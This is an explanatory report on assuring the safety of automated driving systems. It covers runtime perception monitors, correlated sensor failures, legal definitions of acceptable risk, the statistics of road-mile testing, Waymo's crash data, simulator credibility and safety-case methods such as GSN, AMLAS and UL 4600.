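*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) checks perception with an algorithm that has no trained parameters. A lidar sends out beams at fixed angles, one above another, and the points where neighbouring beams land are almost level on flat road but rise steeply on an obstacle. The checker marks an obstacle when the slope changes by more than 10 degrees. The researchers can therefore calculate how tall an object must be at each distance for the checker to be certain of detecting it. They combine the distance at which detection is certain with the car's braking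 to get a maximum safe speed.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), a later version of this design, runs the checker alongside a learned driving model in CARLA, the simulator used in the steering study. To imitate a missed obstacle, the researchers replayed actions the model had taken on an empty road. With a stationary obstacle in its lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without the checker and in none with it. When the obstacle was in the next lane, where it posed no danger, the car finished only one of ten runs with the original checker. The researchers then gave the checker the learned model's estimate of where the lanes were, and had it ease off the throttle instead of braking for obstacles in the next lane. With these changes, the car finished seven runs.

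Using different kinds of sensor protects against failures that affect only one kind. Darkness hampers a camera but not a lidar, which supplies its own light, and radar copes with fog better than either. *Perception Simplex* gives a rule of thumb that lidar range shrinks about tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog. A range of 75 metres would fall to 7.5 metres in haze and 75 centimetres in dense fog, both less than the minimum of 12 metres that a car at 50 km/h needs to stop on a dry road.

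Once the checker raises an alarm, the car needs a safe place to stop. Pulling over is usually better than stopping in lane, which may be dangerous on a motorway or in a tunnel. Either manoeuvre must be possible with whatever sensors, power and brakes still work.

### Two proposals from 2025

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) proposes FAME, in which engineers write a rule in a formal language for signals that change over time, and a tool turns it into a monitoring program. Yang and Wang tested it on YOLOv4, a widely used detector, with the rule that anything classified as a pedestrian within a 30-metre cone ahead must keep a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames until it leaves the cone. The monitor checks the detector's labels, confidences and bounding boxes, and uses less than 0.1% of the detector's processor time. If the detector breaks the rule, the car can stop,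 switch to a backup component, or continue more slowly with a larger gap.

The researchers ran 100 ordinary scenarios in CARLA and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs, so the true false-alarm rate is at most 3.6% per run at 95% confidence. In the difficult runs, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. With so few failures, the true share caught could be anywhere from about 79% to 99%.

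In both missed cases, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and suggest a new rule that a true pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". But on a real road, the monitor has no ground truth against which to check this rule. The original rule, as written, also applies only to people the detector has recognised as pedestrians, so anyone it fails to recognise would not trigger the rule.

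*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a method that monitors operating conditions as well as the model. Its case study is the object detector of an automated valet parking system. The method traces each hazard to measurable conditions, such as light, fog, rain and speed, and connects these in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with a probability for each link. In operation, the network combines current measurements with uncertainty about the model and its data to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly. This could give a warning before the detector fails, but the limits on operating conditions need review. In a published example of limits learned from simulation, one rule excludes speeds above about 44 km/h, while another permits speeds above 57 km/h in overlapping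 conditions.

### When failures share a cause

Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 1 object in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, or once in a million. Now suppose 5% of each detector's misses have a cause, such as fog, that makes both miss the same object. These shared misses occur 0.05 × 0.001 of the time, or once in 20,000, which is about 50 times the rate for independent misses. A third detector with the same weakness would barely help.

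Safety engineers call the 5% the beta factor, and it is hard to measure. In a test with 20,000 objects, developers should expect about one joint miss. To show with 95% confidence that the joint rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million independent objects with no joint misses.

The same error makes video look safer than it is. Successive frames are almost identical, so whatever causes a detector to miss a pedestrian in one frame can also cause it to miss her in the next. If a detector misses her in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability that it misses her in ten consecutive frames (one second at ten frames per second) is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If 5% of misses have a cause that lasts for all ten frames, the probability is about 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

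Such a run of misses can be fatal. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracking software loses a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If misses were independent from frame to frame, 14 in a row would be practically impossible at a 10% miss rate. Yet in one of the FAME scenarios, glare from a low sun made the detector miss a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row.

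### Can a verifiable monitor make an unverifiable model acceptable?

Yang and Wang argue that a runtime monitor can lower the safety level required of a neural network, under a provision of ISO 26262 called ASIL decomposition. This lets engineers divide a demanding safety requirement between two sufficiently independent components. In their example, the function requires ASIL D, the strictest level, and the monitor meets ASIL B. But the standard would then require the neural network to meet ASIL B too. If the network receives only ordinary quality management, the monitor has to meet ASIL D. The independence of FAME's monitor is also doubtful, because it relies on the detector's output to establish that a pedestrian is present.

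A monitor that reads the model's internal values can have the same blind spots as the model. In the RiskMonitor study, 11% to 21% of collisions were with objects that the driving model had not detected. A simpler version of the monitor, which reads only the model's internal values, caught a smaller share of these collisions than of the others when set to the same false alarm rate. A second neural network would avoid some of these blind spots but would be as hard to verify as the first. The lidar checker avoids both problems, but its guarantee depends on clear enough air, working sensors and obstacles that stay still or move away.

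Unnecessary stops also cause harm. Suppose a checker stops the car unnecessarily once every 1,000 km, and one in 1,000 of these stops leads to a rear-end crash. That adds one crash per million kilometres. If the car would otherwise hit undetected obstacles twice per million kilometres and the checker prevents 90% of these crashes, it prevents 1.8 crashes over the same distance. With twice as many unnecessary stops, it would cause two crashes, more than it prevents, though perhaps less serious ones. Uber's system in Tempe delayed braking by one second because of false alarms of this kind.

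Defenders of checkers reply that a checker has a far easier task than a driver because it must detect solid objects in the car's path but need not identify them. They add that if the checker places an obstacle too close, the car loses time but is no less safe. The system also doesn't have to brake at once. When Bansal and colleagues instead sent the obstacle's position back to the planner in a second simulator, the car drove around the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. Bansal and colleagues defend the use of learned lane estimates by comparing lane detection to the brakes, because a car that cannot find its lane is unsafe with or without a checker.

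The first part of this reply is persuasive. A checker that needs no labels would have avoided the confusion over whether Elaine Herzberg was a vehicle or a bicycle. It might well have stopped the car, but its guarantee would not have covered her because she was walking across the road. The comparison with brakes is weaker, since low sun could hide both an obstacle and the lane markings from the same cameras. By the researchers' own equations, the new design has a higher risk than the original checker when both kinds of detection fail. A verifiable monitor can therefore justify trusting an unverifiable model with stationary obstacles in clear air, below a calculated speed, but the developer still needs evidence about the model to trust it with a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

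### How far agreement on monitors goes

Two assessors who run the same monitor at the same setting on the same recordings should get the same false alarm and miss rates. But results from different developers are hard to compare, because *TRIM* counts frames with a missed object and RiskMonitor counts plans that pass too close to someone. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of aircraft landing, proposes common measures: the share of dangerous images that a monitor filters out, the share it lets through, and the share of safe images it wrongly rejects. Car developers could adopt these measures, but they would still have to agree on what counts as dangerous.

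The evidence that monitors reduce harm is stronger than the evidence for coverage or robustness, since monitors have prevented collisions in simulators. This is harder to show on the road, because after a car brakes, it may be unclear whether it needed to. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes one solution, which is to record simulated runs without the monitor and replay them with it switched on.

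Official documents accept the general approach. ISO 26262 provides for redundant components, IEEE 2846 covers the assumptions behind safety envelopes, and ISO/PAS 8800 has clauses on monitoring in operation, according to Yang and Wang. There is still no agreed limit on how many hazards a monitor may miss or how often it may stop a car without cause. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned driving models, lists safety assurance in operation among the open problems.

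## How safe is safe enough, and how much driving would show it

A limit on how many hazards a monitor may miss has to come from a limit on how much harm the whole vehicle may do. Lawmakers and engineers have proposed three limits on harm, and a vehicle can meet one but not another. Even with an agreed limit, deaths are so rare per mile driven that a developer can test for years without showing that a vehicle meets it.

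### Three thresholds

Engineers consider a system safe when it poses no unreasonable risk, and ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both base their definitions of safety on this threshold. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. No vehicle has zero risk, so somebody has to decide how much is reasonable, and neither standard gives a figure for an automated driving system.

A positive risk balance means automated vehicles cause less harm overall than human drivers would. In 2017, the German government's ethics commission on automated driving made this a condition for licensing them.

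Parity with a competent and careful human driver is a stricter test, because the average driver is sometimes drunk, exhausted or reading messages. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 10 people per billion miles on average, and the competent and careful ones kill 6. An ADS that kills 8 has a positive risk balance but fails the stricter test. Its risk may or may not count as unreasonable, depending on who defines the term.

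### The legal wording

The United Nations drafted two regulations on automated driving systems in parallel. Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, and a Global Technical Regulation also applies to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own. The January draft of the global text requires an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In Regulation No. 185, the comparison with a careful driver is in paragraph 3.2.3(b), according to a British proposal on guidance listed by UNECE.

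The law firm Sidley Austin points out in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the global draft's performance requirements are qualitative rather than numerical. One is that the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause a collision". Read literally, this requirement is absolute, although the rest of the draft accepts some remaining risk.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines risk as unreasonable if the overall level for occupants and other road users is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle in comparable transportation services and situations". The comparison applies within the ODD, so a robotaxi is compared with a person driving a taxi on the same streets. The definition doesn't require that person to be careful, and a vehicle passes if it is as safe as the human driver. This is the 2022 wording.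 *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026, and the draft recitals on the legal site Europalov give alignment with the UN framework as one reason to adapt several definitions.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to ensure authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with these vehicles than they would be without them (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

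| Law | Comparison | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Draft UN Regulation No. 185 | A competent and careful human driver | At least the same level of safety |
| EU 2022/1426, original text | A manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations | No increase in overall risk |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Careful and competent human drivers | The same level of safety or higher |
| The same Act, second aim | Britain's roads without these vehicles | Better road safety |

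An ADS can meet the first British aim and still miss the second. If it is 20% safer per mile than the drivers it replaces, but cheap rides draw people off trains and raise total mileage by 30%, deaths rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Testing a single vehicle cannot detect this effect, so the second aim is in effect a requirement on transport policy.

On 17 June 2026, the UK government published ten draft safety principles for consultation (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

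### Where the laws contradict themselves

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) examines how European rules use the words "safety" and "risk". It covers the EU regulation, the British Act, German law and UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping. None of these defines either word, so the researchers inferred from context whether each text treats safety as absolute, meaning no risk, or relative, meaning low enough risk.

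The UN and EU texts consistently use a relative notion of safety, and the British Act is the clearest of the group. The German implementing regulation contradicts itself. One clause says that operating the vehicle must not endanger life and limb, another allows danger up to the general risk typical of local traffic, and an annex calls for test cases that can show the vehicle to be safer than human-driven ones. A vehicle exactly as safe as human-driven ones would satisfy only the second of these provisions. The regulation also requires the authority to revoke a permit if hazards to life cannot be ruled out, and nobody can rule them out for any vehicle on a public road.

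Some of the confusion is about which kind of failure the law covers. The German text sets a minimum time to collision of three seconds at intersections. A manufacturer that wants to deviate must make a safety evaluation, and following ISO 26262 counts as a proper evaluation. But when a car leaves too little time at an intersection with all its electronics working, the relevant standard is ISO 21448, which covers functions that are not good enough.

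The label "inconsistent" therefore fits German law much better than European rules in general. Missing definitions still leave it unclear elsewhere whether blocking an ambulance or breaking a traffic rule counts as harm. The researchers also attribute the phrase about a competently and carefully driven vehicle to both the UN and EU definitions, but the 2022 EU definition doesn't contain it.

### Who is the careful driver?

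Draft guidance on the UN regulation, which UNECE summarises, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept, so there is no actual driver to measure. Under the draft, manufacturers must explain how they determine and apply the concept, allowing for national differences. They may use a reference driver, a behaviour-based approach or a combination, and the guidance does not presume that any of these is better. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for possible adoption.

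A reference driver can be a set of equations, like the one UN Regulation No. 157 includes for motorway cut-ins. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge that another car is cutting in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and can then brake at up to 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s². In the cut-in described earlier, the other car was 12 metres ahead and 20 km/h slower. The gap shrinks by 6.4 metres in the 1.15 seconds before braking starts, and stopping the approach within the remaining 5.6 metres takes braking of about 2.8 m/s². The modelled driver can avoid this crash, so the ADS must too. If the other car were 50 km/h slower, the gap would shrink by 16 metres in the same 1.15 seconds, so the cars would collide before braking started. That collision counts as unpreventable, and the ADS is not required to avoid it.

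This rule is workable because two assessors using the same equations get the same answer, and they can judge each scenario without waiting for fatal crashes. One limit is that somebody had to choose the 0.75 seconds. Another is that a model for cut-ins doesn't cover a child behind a parked van, where a careful driver helps mainly by having already slowed down.

Assessors would lose some of that agreement under the draft guidance, because one manufacturer may compare its ADS with equations and another with insurance records, and both can claim to match the same hypothetical driver. The threshold is now clearly in official use, which settles one of the four questions for an accepted measure, but it still has no numerical value.

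### Fewer deaths, but more dead cyclists

Suppose an ADS replaces human drivers across a region, and traffic deaths over some fixed distance change like this:

| Killed | Human drivers | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 60 | 20 |
| Pedestrians | 30 | 12 |
| Cyclists | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

The system halves deaths, so it has a positive risk balance and meets the second British aim. It probably meets the EU definition too, because that definition uses the "overall" level of risk, which combines the risk to cyclists with the risk to occupants. One could still argue that cyclists are "other road users" whose own risk has increased.

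Judging the ADS against the careful-driver threshold requires more information. If the extra cyclists died because the ADS passes bicycles too closely, a careful driver would have left more room, and the system falls short in that manoeuvre whatever the total number of deaths. But if people cycle twice as much because the streets feel calmer, 18 deaths is a 10% lower risk per mile cycled, and the table is misleading.

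The phrase "unreasonable risk" leaves this case to the assessor's judgment. An assessor might well call it unreasonable to protect people who chose to ride in the vehicle partly by increasing the risk to people who didn't. That seems right when the developer could fix the close passes at modest cost, but it is much less obvious when the only alternative is to keep the human drivers and the 100 deaths that come with them.

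### Koopman's objections to counting

The safety researcher Philip Koopman has argued for years that a better overall safety record than human drivers is not enough. He makes the case at length in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and again, with the law professor William Widen, in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). One of his examples is shifting risk onto vulnerable people, but several others don't concern who gains and who loses.

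A safety threshold based on the death rate has a practical problem with timing. It is meant to guide the decision to launch, but the developer cannot know the death rate at that point because the evidence comes only from driving after launch.

He also objects that we don't treat human drivers this way. A driver who runs a red light and kills someone cannot defend herself with twenty years of safe driving. If an ADS drives negligently in one kind of situation, a good average elsewhere should not excuse its maker. Similarly, vehicle law requires a maker to fix a dangerous defect even in a model that is safer than most. Some harms also do not appear in casualty figures. In 2023, San Francisco firefighters complained that driverless cars had blocked their engines, and blocking an engine can lead to a death without any collision.

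The main reply is that people also die on the roads while automated vehicles are delayed. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, RAND, 2017) compared launching the vehicles when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect. It found that launching early saved more lives in most of the futures it modelled, and in some the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades. This result depends on the vehicles improving faster because they are in use, and on the public tolerating the deaths they cause in the meantime.

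Nolte and colleagues share much of Koopman's view of harm but see no need for his new definition of risk. The general risk-management standard ISO 31000 already defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the objectives can include mobility or obeying the law. They argue that Koopman and Widen's added term "loss", which covers injured animals and harmful side effects on society, mostly replaces the difficulty of defining "risk" with the difficulty of defining "loss".

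Koopman's objections are strongest against using a positive risk balance as the only criterion. Total harm still matters, because a vehicle that killed more people than human drivers do would not be worth adopting, even if it followed every rule of good conduct. The sensible position is to require both a positive risk balance and no pattern of negligent driving. This doesn't settle how long a maker may take to correct a single persistent fault in a vehicle whose overall safety record is excellent.

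### What the public asks for

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. Each judged whether a stated frequency of traffic deaths was acceptable, some for human-driven vehicles and others for self-driving ones. The researchers fitted a curve to each group's answers and compared the frequencies that equal shares of the two groups accepted. To be tolerable, self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half the respondents wanted far less risk, about a hundredth of the current level.

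Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants for *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* and also found that people demand very high levels of safety. They traced this partly to the better-than-average effect, people's tendency to rate themselves above most others. Someone who believes she drives more safely than 80% of people will see an ADS of average safety as a step down, even if she is wrong about herself. The other cause was an aversion to letting an algorithm drive, and both causes proved hard to change.

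Turning these answers straight into law would be a mistake, because few people have a feel for the difference between one death per million and one per hundred million, and a questionnaire doesn't show respondents the downsides of waiting. Deliberative research, in which participants learn about a subject and discuss it before giving a view, suits the question better. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* is a study of this kind for the British safety principles. Still, the surveys suggest that a vehicle can meet every legal threshold above and fall well short of what many people say they want.

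### Why road miles run out

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND worked out how far a test fleet would have to drive to prove itself. They started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If an ADS has that same rate, call it λ, the probability that it drives n miles without a death is e^(−λn). To claim with 95% confidence that it is no worse, a developer needs a distance at which a deathless record would be only 5% likely for a system as bad as that:

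n = −ln(0.05) / λ = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph, day and night, would need twelve and a half years to drive the roughly 275 million miles required to show that it is safe, assuming no deaths. A safe system could still have one death during the test, but the required distance would then rise to about 435 million miles.

All this shows only that the ADS is no worse than human drivers. Showing that it is slightly better takes many more miles. Suppose its true death rate is 20% below the human one. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the ADS about 99. A count of 99 typically varies by chance by about 10 in either direction (the square root of 99), so the gap of 25 is about two and a half times the usual variation. A developer needs a gap of that size for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.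 At a tenth of the distance, the gap would be about 2.5 deaths and the usual variation about 3, so the test could not reliably distinguish the two rates.

Crashes that happen more often accumulate faster. Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for reported injuries and reported crashes:

| | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
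| Miles without any, to show "no worse" | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A large improvement also takes less driving to show than a small one. For an ADS that cuts deaths by 80%, around 580 million miles would be enough, because human drivers would cause about six deaths over that distance and the ADS about one. Proving a modest gain takes the billions of miles that people often cite.

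The required distance depends on the threshold. Drunk drivers are involved in about 30% of American traffic deaths. If excluding them lowers the death rate by that much, an ADS has to drive 390 million miles without a death to show that it meets the threshold. The factor of four from Liu, Yang and Xu requires 1.1 billion miles, and a factor of 100 requires 27.5 billion. Cyclists are about 3% of those killed on American roads, so showing that an ADS is no worse for them would take some 9 billion miles without a cyclist's death. A regulator can set a separate threshold for cyclists, but no developer could use death counts to show before launch that a vehicle meets it.

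The formula also assumes that the vehicle, its software and the roads stay the same throughout. Developers change their software long before they reach such distances, and there is a separate dispute over how much the miles driven with an old version count toward a new one.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the largest published record of driving without a human at the wheel in the United States, with 127 million miles by the end of September 2025. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo reports about 90% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse and about 80% fewer with any injury.

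In the peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Waymo's own researchers analysed the first 56.7 million miles (Kusano and colleagues, 2025). Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent than for human drivers, and crashes that injured cyclists or motorcyclists were each 82% less frequent. The largest reduction, 96%, was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Crashes with serious injuries were 85% less frequent, but there were so few that the margin of error is wide. Unlike the invented system, Waymo's cars therefore did not make cyclists worse off.

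The comparison is fairly well designed. Companies must report crashes of driverless vehicles to the federal road safety agency, so Waymo cannot quietly omit the bad ones, and the analysis counts crashes regardless of fault. The human benchmark comes from police records for similar vehicles on surface streets in the same counties, weighted to match the districts where Waymo drives most.

Its weakest part is the correction for crashes not reported to the police. A federal estimate puts these at 32% of human drivers' injury crashes, and including them raises the human crash rate by almost half (1 / 0.68 = 1.47). Without this correction, an 80% reduction would shrink to about 71%, and the conclusion would still hold.

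The benchmark is also the average of all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. No agency counts the miles that careful people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. If their rate were half the average, a crash rate 80% below average would be 60% below theirs. Waymo's record is good evidence of a positive risk balance for injuries and somewhat weaker evidence that its cars are as safe as a careful driver. It provides little evidence about motorways, where Waymo began offering rides to the public only in November 2025.

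Insurance claims give a partial check on safety. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with a baseline from more than 500,000 claims against human drivers. Human drivers would have produced 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over that distance, while Waymo had nine and two. Claims depend on liability, so they leave out most crashes that other people caused. Waymo staff co-wrote the study, so it isn't fully independent.

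Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), University of Central Florida researchers with no tie to Waymo, compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automation, from many makers, with 35,133 crashes of human-driven vehicles in *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents*. The automated vehicles did better in most situations, but their odds of a crash were 5.25 times as high at dawn and dusk and nearly twice as high in turns. The data do not include mileage and mix driverless cars with driver-assistance systems, so the figures cannot be compared with Waymo's, but they are a reason to ask Waymo for results by time of day.

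The record is largely inconclusive on deaths. It includes at least two fatal crashes. In one, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind and a second car then struck him. The software appears not to have been at fault in either crash, but a fair comparison has to count both because the figures for human drivers include the same kind of crash.

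At the national rate, 127 million miles of driving would result in about 1.4 deaths. A system exactly as deadly as the average driver would have a 25% chance of covering that distance without a death, and a system half as deadly would have a 50% chance. Neither zero nor two fatal crashes would therefore show which kind of system it was. The expectation that Waymo also prevents deaths rests on the large fall in serious injuries. That inference is reasonable because much the same crashes cause both, but it could be wrong if the ADS had a rare fault that caused few but very severe crashes.

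### Simulation in place of miles

A simulator can run a year's worth of cut-ins in an afternoon without risk to anyone, and developers already rely on simulation for scenarios too rare or dangerous to stage. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022), also at Waymo, reconstructed fatal crashes from an area of Arizona in simulation. They replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, first with the Waymo system and then with a model of a sober human who is always looking at the danger. The human model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and the Waymo system avoided 75%. This is about as direct a test of parity with a careful driver as anyone has published, but Waymo built the ADS, the human model and the test.

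To turn simulated failures into a crash rate, a developer must also know how often each scenario occurs on the road. Suppose an ADS crashes in 2 of 10,000 simulated cut-ins, and real cars meet a cut-in every 50 miles. The estimated rate is then one such crash per 250,000 miles. If cars actually meet a cut-in every 25 miles, the true rate is twice the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the error.

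Errors in a simulator's physics matter just as much. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h stops in 12.1 metres. If the real car brakes at only 7.2 m/s², which is 10% less, it needs 13.4 metres. The simulator can then report a near miss when the real car would have hit a pedestrian. For a learned component, the simulated images matter too. The steering network, for example, reacted differently to two versions of artificial fog.

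The new rules deal with this by requiring assessment of the simulator itself. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the UN texts require test environments to meet strict credibility criteria. Sidley adds that authorities may require demonstrations, audits or further tests. The EU regulation of 2022 has assessors look at five properties of a simulation: what it can represent, how accurately it matches real data, whether its code and data are sound, whether its users have the necessary training, and whether it suits the ODD in question.

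Outsiders can check a simulator's accuracy better than its other qualities. The developer runs the same scenario on a test track and in the simulator, then compares when each car detected the pedestrian, when it braked and where it stopped. The developer has to repeat this at several speeds and in several kinds of weather, and some of the comparisons should use runs that were not used to tune the simulator. A match in dry daylight is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate at night in the rain. How close the match must be depends on the claim. An error of half a metre doesn't matter if the simulated car stops ten metres short of the pedestrian, but if it stops only 30 centimetres short, the simulation doesn't show that the real car would stop in time.

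The developer can also use the simulator to predict the rates of events common enough to count, such as hard braking or minor collisions per million miles, before the cars drive those miles. If these predictions are wrong, there is no reason to trust the simulator's estimates of deaths. Accurate predictions justify some trust in those estimates, but only for the kinds of event that the simulator's builders included.

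## The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers use it to combine figures from simulation, road miles and component tests, because no single figure is enough to show that a vehicle is safe enough. Britain has required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms for decades, and several companies now write them for automated driving systems (ADSs).

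### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the detector finds pedestrians on rainy nights". Evidence is whatever supports a claim, such as a test report or the minutes of a review. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. It may concern the claim (the detector misses people with umbrellas), the evidence (the labellers overlooked some pedestrians in the images) or the step between them (the test images come from another city).

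Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles contain claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how a goal divides into smaller goals, and circles contain solutions, GSN's word for references to evidence. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. A small diamond under a goal means nobody has supported it yet. The notation makes missing evidence easy to spot, but a complete tree can still contain a bad inference.

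An invented case for the pedestrian detector in a robotaxi might contain this branch:

| GSN element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal 1 | The detector is safe enough for a robotaxi in one mapped district at up to 50 km/h |
| Context | The operational design domain (ODD) includes nights and light rain |
| Strategy | Argue separately for each combination of weather and time of day |
| Goal 2 | On rainy nights, the detector finds at least 85% of pedestrians within 50 metres |
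| Justification | The customer and the supplier agreed on 85% |
| Assumption | The test pedestrians are typical of the district on rainy nights |
| Solution | Test report: the detector found 880 of 1,000 labelled pedestrians, one image each |

The lowest step is fairly well supported. If the 1,000 pedestrians are independent examples, finding 880 of them supports a true detection rate of at least 86% with 95% confidence.

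The step from Goal 2 to Goal 1 is the weakest. The test uses one image of each pedestrian, but a car's camera records dozens as it approaches them. If the misses occur at random, the detector will find almost everyone within a few frames. But if 12% of people carry large umbrellas and the detector misses them for that reason, it will miss them in every frame. The test report would look the same in both cases. To answer this defeater, the developer could test on video and rewrite Goal 2 as a limit on how long any pedestrian goes undetected. If the detector fails that test, the developer has to improve it or exclude rainy nights from Goal 1.

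The 85% figure is also weak, because an agreement between two companies doesn't show that it is safe. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), a published safety case, has the same problem. It requires the pedestrian detector to be 93% accurate within 80 metres. Borg and colleagues took that figure from an illustrative example in the guidance they were following, then checked in simulation that the system worked at that accuracy. The check is useful, but nobody derived the 93% from an acceptable level of risk.

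### AMLAS, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the University of York's method for building a safety case for a learned component. The method has six stages, and each ends with an argument that developers write by filling in a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) template. A full case uses 34 items, including documents, data sets and the model itself.

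Borg and colleagues applied it to SMIRK, software that makes a simulated car brake for pedestrians. When radar detects an object that the car would reach in under four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network rejects images unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. The ODD is deliberately easy: a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

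1. Scoping produces the safety requirements that the learned component must meet, derived from those of the whole vehicle. SMIRK must neither miss pedestrians nor brake without cause. The team rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake, an argument that a robotaxi developer could not use. AMLAS assumes that the vehicle-level requirements are correct and leaves their justification to the vehicle's own safety case.
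2. The requirements stage turns these into measurable limits on performance and robustness, with results from a review or simulation to show that they are the right ones. SMIRK may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and must locate them to within 50 centimetres. The requirements cover only upright people, so someone lying on the road is out of scope.
3. The data stage produces requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, then training data, test data and verification data, with a log of how the team made them. The developers must not see the verification data, or they could tune the model to pass. SMIRK's images show 50% men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children. The mix resembles that of pedestrians killed in Sweden, but the team raised the share of women to reduce possible bias.
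4. Learning produces the trained model, a log of design decisions and the results on the developers' own test data.
5. Verification produces results on the hidden data, or mathematical proofs, and a log of how the team obtained them.
6. Deployment produces test results for the complete system in realistic scenarios and a log of erroneous behaviour.

On the developers' own test data, SMIRK's detector found 99.8% of pedestrians within 80 metres. It also made 444 false detections in 105,588 images, or 0.42 per 100 images, above the limit of 0.1. Adding the second network cut false detections to 13 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 173 to 193. According to the published counts, every one of these misses happened within 50 metres, where the car has least time to brake, but an average over 80 metres does not show this.

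The scenario tests have a gap that the team seems not to have noticed. Borg and colleagues selected 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 combinations and stated that they cover every pair of values. Twenty-five scenarios cannot do this, because six kinds of pedestrian and five walking directions form 30 pairs, and each scenario contains only one of them. The published list covers 21 of the 30, and the pedestrian walks straight towards the car in only one scenario. A few more simulator runs would cover the missing pairs. Outsiders can find the gap only because the team published the whole safety case.

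### UL 4600 and Assurance 2.0

ISO 26262 recommends particular methods, such as fault injection, for each safety level. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020 with Philip Koopman as its principal author, instead requires a safety case and lists what the case has to address, along with common pitfalls. For a pedestrian detector, the developer has to argue that the training data are adequate, but the standard doesn't prescribe a method for showing this or a minimum detection rate. An assessor independent of the development team then judges the argument.

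This lets developers adopt a new technique without waiting for a committee to revise the standard. It also means two companies can use very different evidence to show that they conform. AMLAS is one way to write the part of a UL 4600 case that concerns a learned component.

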